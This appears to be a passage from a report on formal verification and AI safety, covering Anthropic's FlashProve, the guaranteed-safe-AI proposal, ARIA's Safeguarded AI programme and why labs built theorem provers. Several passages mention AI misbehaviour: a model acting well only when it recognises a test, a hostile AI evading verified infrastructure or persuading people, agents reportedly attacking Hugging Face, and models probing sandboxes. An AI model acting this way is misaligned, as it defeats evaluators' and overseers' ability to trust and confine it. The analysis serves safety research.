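Three versions of the system therefore exist: the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code. Anthropic doesn't promise that they match, but supplies a visual tool to help people compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. OpenAI had given readers no such warning that its paper and Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations differed.

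The prover is not formally verified. This doesn't affect soundness, because the verifier rejects the files a faulty prover produces, just as a proof assistant's kernel rejects an invalid proof from a bad tactic. But secrecy depends on the prover hiding the weights correctly, so a bug there could leak them even if every proof checked. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that somebody might also learn about the weights by timing how long proofs take, a risk Anthropic left out of this version.

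The soundness theorem also depends on cryptographic assumptions that nobody knows how to prove. For example, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on applying the approach to production services, treats a hash function as perfectly random and assumes the commitment scheme is secure. Its soundness claim also depends on several steps that the researchers argued on paper and not in Lean, and they note that they have not yet checked some of the scheme's constants against the literature.

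Another reason Anthropic used Lean was that Claude had helped to optimise the system. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude found new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. According to Infobae, Anthropic therefore included formal statements that people can audit.

### What it costs

The team tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that stores each weight in four bits. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. FlashProve works only with models of this type.

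| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Size of one proof (1,024 tokens) | about 19 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Chip time compared with ordinary serving | about 72 times, and 94 at the heaviest load |

Earlier systems were much slower. Infobae reports, citing Anthropic, that a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve does this in about nine seconds. Its 72-fold overhead is still too high for proving every reply a company sends, though it might be acceptable for a random sample.

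The comparison also makes ordinary serving look a little faster than it is. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* explains that Anthropic compared FlashProve with the time a standard inference program takes to process prompts. Reading a prompt usually takes less chip time per token than writing a reply, and checking every reply token made no measurable difference to FlashProve's speed, so the multiple would probably be lower for long replies.

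Compatibility may be a bigger obstacle than cost. FlashProve covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring next token. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic and usually choose among likely tokens at random. Ticong reports that when the researchers tested 192 replies from ordinary inference, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A provider would have to change how it serves the model, or accept looser matching that gives customers less assurance.

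*Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, points out two other gaps. FlashProve doesn't check how a model samples its words, and it accepts a reply that has been cut short as complete, so an intruder could remove a warning from the end of an answer. Sable covers both cases, but its proofs are 6 to 27 times larger, and nobody has yet machine-checked its protocol.

### What an outside evaluator would learn

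An independent evaluator's tests for dangerous behaviour matter only if the company then serves the same model that was tested. Today the evaluator has to take the company's word for this, since a small change to the weights may not show in a few replies. With FlashProve, the evaluator could record the commitment during testing, and anyone could later check replies against it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, identified this use as technically feasible and commercially attractive, because developers also want to detect tampering by insiders.

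The proof would establish that the deployed weights are the same ones that were evaluated, but not that they are safe. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test and behaves badly afterwards, every proof is still valid because the weights haven't changed. FlashProve only links the evaluator's evidence to the deployed system, so the quality of that evidence matters as much as before.

The proof also wouldn't cover some safeguards. Anthropic protects its most powerful models with classifiers, which are separate systems that block dangerous requests and replies. A proof about the main model's weights doesn't show that the classifiers were running.

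ENTER.CO suggests that a regulator could require proof that a company serves only approved models, without seeing the weights or hardware. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) adds that auditors might use such proofs to check a company's other commitments. But a proof attached to one reply can't show what the company's other machines were doing. To slow the training of new models, regulators would need evidence about all of a company's computing capacity, and FlashProve could provide only part of it.

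In the guaranteed safe AI framework, FlashProve has a precise specification and a strong verifier, and it needs almost no world model because its claim is about a calculation. The specification can be this precise only because it doesn't address harm.

### Two projects and two purposes

Anthropic's summary of FlashProve lists uses "ranging from consumer products to internal security" and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. Software developers could also use them to prove that an advanced model had reviewed their code.

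Anthropic first pursued provable inference as internal security work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, the company placed provable inference among its "moonshot" security projects, which it justified by citing the threat from "the world's best-resourced attackers". According to a 19 October update, this work took a different route from FlashProve. Anthropic had built a separate prototype that runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures caught one rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic also renamed the project "inference verification", because "provable inference" suggested a narrower approach than the project needed.

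The reason may be trust. A digital signature shows that a message came from somebody who holds a secret key, which is useful to a company checking its own servers. It is of little use to an outsider who doubts the company, since the company could sign a reply from any model. FlashProve matters mainly for that outsider, who accepts its overhead in order not to have to trust the provider. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve, and Ticong notes that its public code is an unmaintained research artifact.

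### The four markers

The work with Theorem resembles AlphaProof Code. The proofs are about widely used software, and Anthropic reported entry points proved and bugs found instead of benchmark scores. The stated aim was to make thorough verification practical for many more software projects. РБК-Украина's account names Theorem but no team at Anthropic, so the first marker is blank. The project is security research and relates to AI safety indirectly, since libraries without such bugs would give any attacker, human or AI, fewer ways in.

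FlashProve is the clearest case of safety research among the labs' projects that used a proof assistant. The Frontier Red Team ran it, whereas Anthropic published *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) under the heading "Science". The team more often looks for weaknesses, as in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but it does so to warn people about what AI models can do. FlashProve deals with the operation of an AI system. Its stated aims include independent evaluation and regulation, and these shaped the design, since a company that only wanted to monitor itself could have stopped at signatures. The researchers measured success by the cost and size of the proofs, which show how practical the assurance is, not what a model can do.

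However, FlashProve was written mainly by cryptographers and security researchers, not as part of a theorem-proving effort. They used Lean to check a protocol that Claude had helped improve. This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro wanted from formal proof, except that the proofs were about a cryptographic protocol rather than the AI system itself.

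## Safety researchers who counted on the labs' provers

The researchers who most wanted AI provers for safety did little to build them. They planned on provers improving quickly anyway, because AI companies were already working on them for other reasons.

### What Tegmark and Omohundro expected

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted powerful AI systems to act on the world only through proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They divided the work of producing it into four steps:

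1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the software needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Machine learning already beat human programmers at the first step in tasks such as translation. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They thought the hard part was writing the code and proving it correct, and they expected AI to do both. Secure hardware would then not run code whose proof failed the check.

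They invited readers to help automate verification, but their confidence came from what the labs had already done. They wrote that AI lacked some of the abilities the plan required, but that "trends suggest that it soon will" have them. Their main evidence was OpenAI's GPT-f and Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, which they credited with proving 82.6 per cent of Metamath's theorems. That figure was Meta's score on statements its system had practised on.

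They also had a mathematical reason to expect fast progress. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so a prover has far fewer candidates to search if it finds a useful halfway point. A 40-step proof with two choices at each step has about 1.1 trillion candidates (2⁴⁰), while two separate 20-step proofs have about 2 million between them (2²⁰ + 2²⁰). Claude's agents relied on the same principle in 2026 when they broke Fermat's Last Theorem into thousands of smaller statements.

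Omohundro was still relying on other people's provers in the summer of 2024, after AlphaProof's silver medal. That August, Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proof would not protect people from the AI threats that matter most. In the comments, Omohundro pointed to rapid progress by the AI companies DeepSeek and Harmonic. He relayed experts' forecasts that systems built on language models would "reach human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026", which he believed would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. In another comment he wrote, "I've been waiting for LLMs to reach proficiency at theorem proving". He thought safety researchers should prepare for better provers by doing work such as designing secure hardware.

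The same division of labour appears in a plan Omohundro discussed that summer with Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. Their *Provably Safe AI* started from forecasts of human-level AI by 2027 and proposed rebuilding even money, contracts and voting on formal rules, with "powerful theorem proving AIs" designing the hardware to enforce them. A commenter doubted that anybody could formalize what a good social system is, and thought philosophers were making progress on human values too slowly to help in time.

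Better provers also appeal to some researchers in theoretical alignment, who try to prove general results about how intelligent agents behave. They hope that an AI system might prove a theorem about safe agents once somebody can state it. The theorem would rest on assumptions, for example that people are approximately rational. Supporters accept that the theorem might be too hard to prove, or that nobody might know how to train the prover safely. Critics say that realistic assumptions about biased people are very difficult to formalize, and that a theorem about a simplified agent may not describe a large model.

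### ARIA cancels its machine-learning project

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, set aside money for machine learning. David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, set up the agency's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple pointed out that the major labs' approaches to alignment and safety "do not target any proof-like guarantees", citing the published safety plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He also found that fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods. ARIA looks for fields that are under-explored relative to their importance, so Dalrymple saw this neglect as a reason to spend public money.

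The original programme had three parts: mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, machine learning, and applications. ARIA planned to give the £18 million machine-learning part to a non-profit organisation, according to its *Funded projects*. The money was for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job, so even this part depended on somebody else having built a capable model.

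By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled it, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He wrote that a dedicated team had become much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations.

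The change followed from the labs' general progress, not from their theorem proving in particular. Dalrymple's evidence was data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete. The programme's new thesis, published in May 2026, again cited general measures of capability and listed the AlphaProof article only as further reading.

Dalrymple also expected the labs to benefit from ARIA's work. He said AI companies want hard new tasks to train on, so ARIA would publish its tools and examples for them to use "to advance formal reasoning capabilities". A proof has to cover every case, so a model would find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of software tests. Dalrymple called this "a win-win" because better models would then make ARIA's tools more useful. A government safety programme was in effect offering to support capability research and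 counting on better provers in return.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, described the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. She also gave up part of the programme's original purpose. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a verified component that lets an AI system's output through if it meets a safety specification. Ammann now judged timely international agreement less likely, and turned to making society more resilient.

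ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and concentrated on cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved ARIA's hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper helps much less if people can use an equally capable system without one.

### The argument from cheap proofs to safe AI

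The advocates' reasoning has three premises.

1. **Proofs become cheap.** AI systems learn to prove that complicated software and hardware meet their specifications, quickly and at little cost.
2. **Checkers stay trustworthy.** However intelligent the prover is, it can't get a false theorem past a small, reliable checker.
3. **People can specify safety.** They can write down formally the properties that would prevent serious harm.

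If all three hold, people can use an AI system's work without trusting the system. An operator asks for a design together with a proof that it is safe, runs the checker, and rejects the design if the check fails. A system with harmful goals can refuse to cooperate, but it can't get a dangerous design accepted as safe.

The conclusion also depends on enforcement. Tegmark and Omohundro compared their plan to drug approval, where a company must prove to government experts that its product is safe before selling it. Under their plan, enforcement would be automatic, because governments would require makers of powerful hardware to build machines that run only proven code.

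They argued that nothing weaker than proof would be enough. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if nobody can prove it safe, they reasoned, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way.

A proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to write. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the only proof of its safety checks the states one at a time, no prover will ever produce it. Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. That is sensible for new software but leaves existing systems unprotected, and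 Omohundro conceded that the transition might involve "great hardship and loss of life".

### The difficulty of specifying harm

Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proving. But he objected that modelling the world and writing the specification come first, and he saw little evidence that AI would soon transform either.

He began with NASA's Perseverance rover. Before it landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in its software. The result covered only the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40.

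Harm to people is harder to model. Dickson argued that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together, possibly for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of a specially simplified cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A model would also need data about its starting point. Google's researchers needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

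Misinformation has no clear boundary. A genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context, and a chatbot's developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech. It isn't obvious whose minds a world model would need to include.

One commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a claim nobody made, because the proposals called for narrower guarantees, such as DNA synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". The commenter was right about those proposals, and that property is easy to state because the specification can be a list of forbidden sequences. But Tegmark and Omohundro had also made the broader claim. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, and the defence is a design system that would not produce anything that wasn't "provably safe for humans". A list of known pathogens would not catch a new one, so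 Dickson was right about the broader claim.

Omohundro replied that physics already has a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that engineers have formal models and safety rules for their fields. Other commenters pointed out that nobody calculates the behaviour of ordinary materials from fundamental physics alone. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and fill the gaps with measurements and wide safety margins. A proof that relies on these approximations also relies on the measurements.

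Even a purely digital world causes problems. Another commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server by sending it ordinary requests. Proving that a program does what its author wants is difficult but feasible, whereas proving that it harms nothing else would require a formal description of everything it might affect, including undiscovered bugs.

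Like Dickson, Zac Hatfield-Dodds was a sceptic who liked formal methods. He worked at Anthropic but stressed that he was giving his personal views, and he criticised papers that he thought "substantially over-claim". In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he still wanted the research to continue as part of a broader portfolio.

### Proofs about large neural networks

Another way to make AI safe would be to prove something about the AI system itself, but this is hard to do for large neural networks. For example, the interval method that Google DeepMind used on image classifiers ignores how the numbers in a network depend on each other, so the ranges it calculates for them become too wide when the network has many layers.

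Suppose each layer takes two numbers and returns their sum and their difference:

(x, y) → (x + y, x − y)

Applying the layer twice gives (2x, 2y), so the true range of each number doubles every two layers. The interval method doesn't account for the second layer cancelling part of the first, so its range doubles at every layer. After 20 layers, its estimate is 1,024 times too wide. If the inputs are uncertain by 0.001, the outputs are uncertain by about 1, but the method gives an uncertainty of more than 1,000. Better methods track some of the connections between the numbers but need more computation.

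Dalrymple noted that formal methods had begun to apply to networks with more than 100 million parameters, while the Llama model in Anthropic's FlashProve tests has 400 billion. But scale may be the smaller problem, because researchers also need a property to prove, and nobody knows how to write "doesn't deceive its users" as a condition on the numbers in a network.

In *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who had read Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, described automated proving as promising. The blogger also had an intuition that leading AI systems were "too complex to prove anything about", but no strong argument for it. The blogger's first reaction to the paper's plan was that it would make training new AI on powerful chips impossible.

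Tegmark and Omohundro agreed that language models were "far too messy" to verify easily, and proposed replacing them. They argued that neural networks are unusually good at learning, but that ordinary software can run what a network has learned just as efficiently. Either the AI system would write out its knowledge as code, or researchers would extract it with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. They admitted that a system might need human-level general intelligence before it could turn all its knowledge into code, which could be too late.

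Two years later, Tegmark (2025) reported progress in *Provably Safe AI* on having AI write code together with a proof, with success rates of 82 per cent in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. He also conjectured that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent, which would make more capable systems easier to control. The coding results don't test that conjecture, because writing a verified program for a specified task is very different from turning a whole language model into verified software.

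ARIA is pursuing a more limited way to verify neural networks, based on certificates. Let *x* be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose a neural network chooses an adjustment u(x) at each step. If

|x + u(x)| ≤ |x| whenever |x| ≤ 10

then a room that starts within 10 degrees of its target always stays within 10 degrees, because no step can increase the difference. Here the distance from the target is the certificate. Checking the inequality is much easier than predicting everything the network will do. For complicated systems, Ammann wants AI to find the certificate, and a small trusted checker to confirm it. This suits power grids and industrial machinery, which have measurable quantities that must stay within limits. A general assistant has no such quantity for harm.

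### Verified software around an untrusted system

Omohundro gave the strongest reply to these objections in the comments on Dickson's essay, where he made a narrower claim: "I'm focused on making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks." He wanted software without security holes, encryption without mathematical weaknesses, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and provable controls on the chips that AI systems run on.

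A verified gatekeeper shows why the AI system can then remain a black box. Suppose an AI system proposes doses for a medical pump, and a small program blocks any dose above a limit:

```lean
def guarded (limit : Nat) (ai : Nat → Nat) (input : Nat) : Nat :=
  if ai input ≤ limit then ai input else 0

theorem guarded_safe (limit : Nat) (ai : Nat → Nat) (input : Nat) :
    guarded limit ai input ≤ limit := by
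  unfold guarded
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.zero_le limit
```

Here `ai` can be any function from inputs to doses, so the theorem holds for a network of any size, including one that is trying to cause an overdose. The proof uses no facts about the network's weights.

The guarantee is only as good as the rule, and twenty permitted doses in an hour could still kill a patient. A blocked dose becomes zero, which is dangerous for a patient who needs the drug. The pump also has to deliver the dose the program sends. But doctors and engineers can discuss these problems one at a time, and they already have rules for dealing with most of them.

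The narrower claim also answers much of the objection about the database server. Engineers can prove that the server withstands attacks, rather than that an AI system will never attack any server. The commenter who raised the objection expected security proofs like this to be feasible. Tegmark and Omohundro listed several targets for them in 2023, including a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials and end-to-end encrypted messaging. Google DeepMind and Signal Shot both took up encrypted messaging in 2026.

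A critic replied that a hostile AI could avoid protected infrastructure and build its own in a hidden place. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge" and suggested networks of sensors that provably reveal nothing except a violation of an agreed rule. Verified infrastructure also doesn't stop an AI system from persuading people to do what it wants. The narrower claim is still useful, since blocking common routes to harm reduces risk even if others stay open. But because of these gaps, verified infrastructure can't provide the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro originally promised.

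### The premises after the 2026 results

The premise that proofs become cheap has held up best. Omohundro's experts were right about 2026, when AI provers settled several questions that had been open for decades. The software that Google DeepMind and Anthropic verified is better evidence for safety purposes. Neither lab's results show the full cost, but people had not produced machine-code proofs on this scale before.

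Safety researchers had hoped for a different kind of prover. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted one that dealt only in formal statements, but by 2026 the strongest provers were the labs' most capable general models, working as agents with access to tools. ARIA had cancelled the project that might have funded an alternative. The models that made proofs easier to produce therefore also had the hacking abilities that make verified software urgent. Ammann lists as one of the programme's open questions whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, because untrustworthy agents would be less useful even with a proof checker.

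In 2026, people working with AI found several bugs that let the Lean proof checker accept false theorems. This weakened Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that "even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem." The developers fixed the bugs, and people now check important proofs with several independent kernels. That is probably enough for a mathematical result that thousands of people will examine. It may not be enough for a gatekeeper that approves actions automatically, because its decisions don't get that scrutiny and an attacker might need to fool it only once.

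The critics were most nearly right about specification. The Google DeepMind researchers who verified Signal's library spent most of their effort deciding what to prove, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro had thought that writing and proving code were the hard steps. Ammann now expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and ARIA funds tools that help people examine them. Still, the labs' proofs in 2026 show that experts can specify valuable security properties for real software. None of those proofs used a formal definition of harm to a person or a society, so they don't address Dickson's main argument.

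Another of Dickson's objections has weakened. He argued that a proof about an online chatbot would be worthless to its users, since they couldn't know that it described the system answering them. With FlashProve, users could verify which weights produced a reply without inspecting the provider's machines, though it is still too expensive for routine use. His objection stands for physical devices, because no calculation can establish that the DNA synthesizer in a laboratory matches the one described in the proof.

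Enforcement made the least progress. In 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose which software to verify, and no law or industry standard required them to verify any. Ammann's programme no longer counts on a timely agreement that would make proof a condition of deployment. Its next funding call, open until July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

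## Strategy, incentives or accident: the explanations tested against the cases

The table compares the seven cases on the four markers: team, stated aim, subject and measure of success. Anthropic's two projects have separate rows because they differ on most of the markers.

| Case | Team | Stated aim | Subject | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Meta provers, 2016–2022 | No safety team named | Better reasoning, help for mathematicians, some interest in reliable infrastructure | Library theorems and contest problems | Share of theorems proved |
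| OpenAI's checks on informal reasoning, 2018–2024 | Safety teams, except that process supervision is unclear | Supervising answers that people can't easily judge | Mostly school and contest mathematics in prose | Judges' accuracy, benchmark scores |
| AlphaProof and Nexus | Reinforcement-learning and science researchers | Mathematical reasoning, a partner for mathematicians | Olympiad and open problems | Points, problems solved, cost |
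| General models at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Small groups of researchers and mathematicians | Reporting models' progress, easing the work of referees | Famous theorems and open problems | Problems solved, time taken |
| AlphaProof Code | Google and Google DeepMind researchers, three of them from Nexus | Secure software | Signal's encryption library | Security properties proved, old bugs recognised |
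| Anthropic's library proofs with Theorem | Not named | Verification for many more software projects | 123 open-source libraries | Entry points proved, bugs found |
| FlashProve | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Outside checks on which model a company serves | A protocol for serving AI models | Cost and size of proofs |
| ARIA's machine-learning project | Government safety programme | Safety guarantees based on proof | World models and specifications | None, because ARIA cancelled it |

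Capability researchers built nearly all the provers, and the labs' safety teams hardly used them until FlashProve. Both facts need explaining, and a good explanation of one may not explain the other.

### Four explanations and their predictions

1. Strategy. The leaders of the safety teams considered formal proof, decided that it was a poor use of their people, and wrote down why. In that case there should be written reasons that deal with formal proof and date from roughly when the labs began this work.
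2. Incentives. Labs work on what a machine can score, what attracts public attention and what customers may buy. Companies with different histories should then choose the same targets, and should change targets when the rewards change.
3. Accident. A theorem-proving effort sits wherever its founders happened to work, and its links to safety depend on individuals. The location of the work should then vary between labs, and methods should travel with people.
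4. Correct classification. Proving theorems is a general reasoning skill, so it is capability research for the same reason that training a model to write code is. Proofs should then move to safety teams once their subject bears on safety.

### What safety staff at the labs wrote

In his 2024 talk, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic gave the most detailed reasons of anyone at a lab. He maintained Hypothesis, an open-source Python testing library that he estimated a million developers use. Hypothesis generates many inputs and checks whether the running code satisfies properties the programmer has written down, without a full specification. Anthropic's red team later used this type of testing to look for bugs in Python libraries.

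Hatfield-Dodds called model weights "completely intractable to reason about", even for a small model with a few billion of them. He added that people who treat a computer's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers prove something irrelevant. A short calculation shows why:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶

The exact value of (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 1. The usual 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0, because that format cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. A proof about an idealised network would use the exact value, but the chip would return 0. FlashProve's researchers avoided this mismatch by using a model that computes in whole numbers.

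He also thought that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather see people list what could go wrong and ask why it would or wouldn't happen. He said that making DNA synthesizers prove their products are safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for safety work, because people will keep using unverified machine learning systems for the tasks they do best, where ordinary software won't match them. He also didn't expect AI to remain a tool, since anyone can ask a tool which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run the request in a loop. The 2026 results support this second point, because the strongest provers were general models working as agents.

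These were his personal views, not a lab's decision. No lab seems to have published a fuller assessment. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by an advocate of that proposal, lists his talk and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive written or recorded critiques its author knew of. A formal rejection by OpenAI or Google DeepMind would probably have been on that list.

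The labs' official documents are less explicit. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. They don't name formal proof in their assumptions, but they grant that some approaches offer stronger "theoretical guarantees" and doubt "that they will be ready in time". Formal proof is an obvious candidate, but so are other kinds of theory. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls for a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the argument should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, a colleague should write a report looking for its flaws, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Neither that account nor The Indian Express' *How OpenAI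 plans to make training AI models safer* mentions formal proof, but this is weak evidence because news summaries leave things out.

DeepMind's doubt about timing follows from its other assumptions. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly as computing power and research effort grow. Their plan therefore has to work only for the next few generations of models, and they can test and correct it as they go.

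Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, wanted designs that would hold against a hostile superhuman system. They distinguished a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people can be extremely confident that it is. The main disagreement between the two positions is over how much that confidence is needed. If progress is gradual, testing finds problems while they are still small, and a guarantee against every possible attacker is worth less, but otherwise testing may fail when it matters most.

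Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, is also less worried than many of his colleagues about the default outcome. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort. He also said in the interview that a developer has to produce one set of weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change meant to improve safety has unexpected effects on the others. Somebody with these views could reasonably prefer modest, compatible measures to a complete redesign around proof.

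A verified gatekeeper, however, would sit outside the model and would not change its weights. Shah and colleagues mention something similar, "shields that verify the safety of AI actions", among the measures against AI mistakes. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they consider severe harm from them much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment.

The strategy explanation fails because the labs' work came before most of the stated reasons for it. Google began in 2016 and OpenAI published GPT-f in 2020, while Hatfield-Dodds spoke in October 2024 and DeepMind's plan appeared in April 2025. The 2018 debate paper comes closest to giving an early reason, since it pointed out that sophisticated reasoning uses concepts nobody can formalize. But it used that point to argue for human judges, and only by implication against proof assistants. DeepMind had not rejected verification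 either, since a group there was trying it on neural networks at the time.

The written reasons also apply to only some uses of proof. They are good reasons not to attempt a proof about a large model's weights, or a proof that an action is harmless to people, but they don't apply to the software that confines a model during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published after the company's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July, describes protections that include sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests them by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. These tests can reveal an escape route, but they can't prove that there is none. Confinement code is far smaller than a model, and "no message reaches the internet" is much easier to specify than "no harm". If OpenAI has not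 tried to verify any of this code, the published arguments against formal proof don't explain why.

### What a proof is worth in training

The incentives explanation combines three motives that would lead a lab to act differently. A lab that mainly wants automatic scoring should stay with proof assistants. One that mainly wants prestige should go after famous problems with whatever method works, and one that wants revenue should verify things that paying customers own.

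Automatic scoring is the easiest to examine, because researchers publish their reward formulas. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, trained a prover with 7 billion parameters at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. For each theorem the model writes a batch of attempts, and Lean reports whether each one compiles. The training method then compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of its batch:

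advantage = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a proof gets a reward of 1 if it compiles and 0 otherwise, and 6 of 24 attempts compile. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the successful attempts and less likely to write the failed ones. If all 24 succeed or all 24 fail, no attempt differs from the mean and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore kept only theorems that an earlier version of the model had proved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts.

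Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was Lean's yes-or-no verdict on each proof. Ji and colleagues also tried giving partial credit based on the details of Lean's feedback, but this didn't help. The verdicts required only computing time, whereas OpenAI's process supervision had needed about 800,000 human judgments.

Verified proofs are also useful to labs as training data. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* describes the worry that good human text is running out and that models trained on other models' errors will get worse. Verified proofs are synthetic text without such errors, so companies short of training data have a reason to produce them even if nobody wants the theorems.

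But a kernel can't score anything until someone supplies a statement to prove. Mathematics has a huge stock of statements, and Kuaishou ran a public collection of problems through a public translation model. Software has no such stock, and the New York Times reporter Cade Metz explains that training AI to verify code is much harder because someone must first specify how each application should behave. This explains why the labs spent ten years on mathematics before they turned to software. It also fits Anthropic's choice of properties, since its fuzz tests were already partly written specifications.

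Safety properties are the extreme case of what is hard to score automatically, because the broadest of them have no agreed formal statement. Labs that choose problems they can score automatically will therefore pass over the properties that advocates of guaranteed safe AI most need, even if nobody has decided against safety.

The desire for easy, automatic rewards does not explain two of the cases. OpenAI and DeepMind both tackled the 2025 Olympiad without Lean, so they were still interested in the contest when they no longer needed an automatic grader. AlphaProof Code was a poor choice for a lab that only wanted easy rewards, because DeepMind had to write most of its specifications from scratch.

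### Prestige and revenue

Prestige better predicts the change of method in 2025. It also predicts the return to Lean for research problems, where checked proofs helped to convince the public. OpenAI did not claim the million-dollar prize for its Navier–Stokes result. The business newspaper e15 interprets the announcement as meant to show customers that AI models can now provide a certainty worth paying a great deal for, and the publicity around the results is consistent with that interpretation.

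Industry has wanted such certainty for decades. Intel took up formal verification after a flaw in its Pentium processors cost it about half a billion dollars in 1994, and engineers also use it for aircraft controls and the safety systems of nuclear plants. If revenue had been the main motive, the labs might have started by verifying software. They could reply that the market was too small when each proof took specialists years, and the investment of 2026 does suggest that cheaper proofs made the market more attractive.

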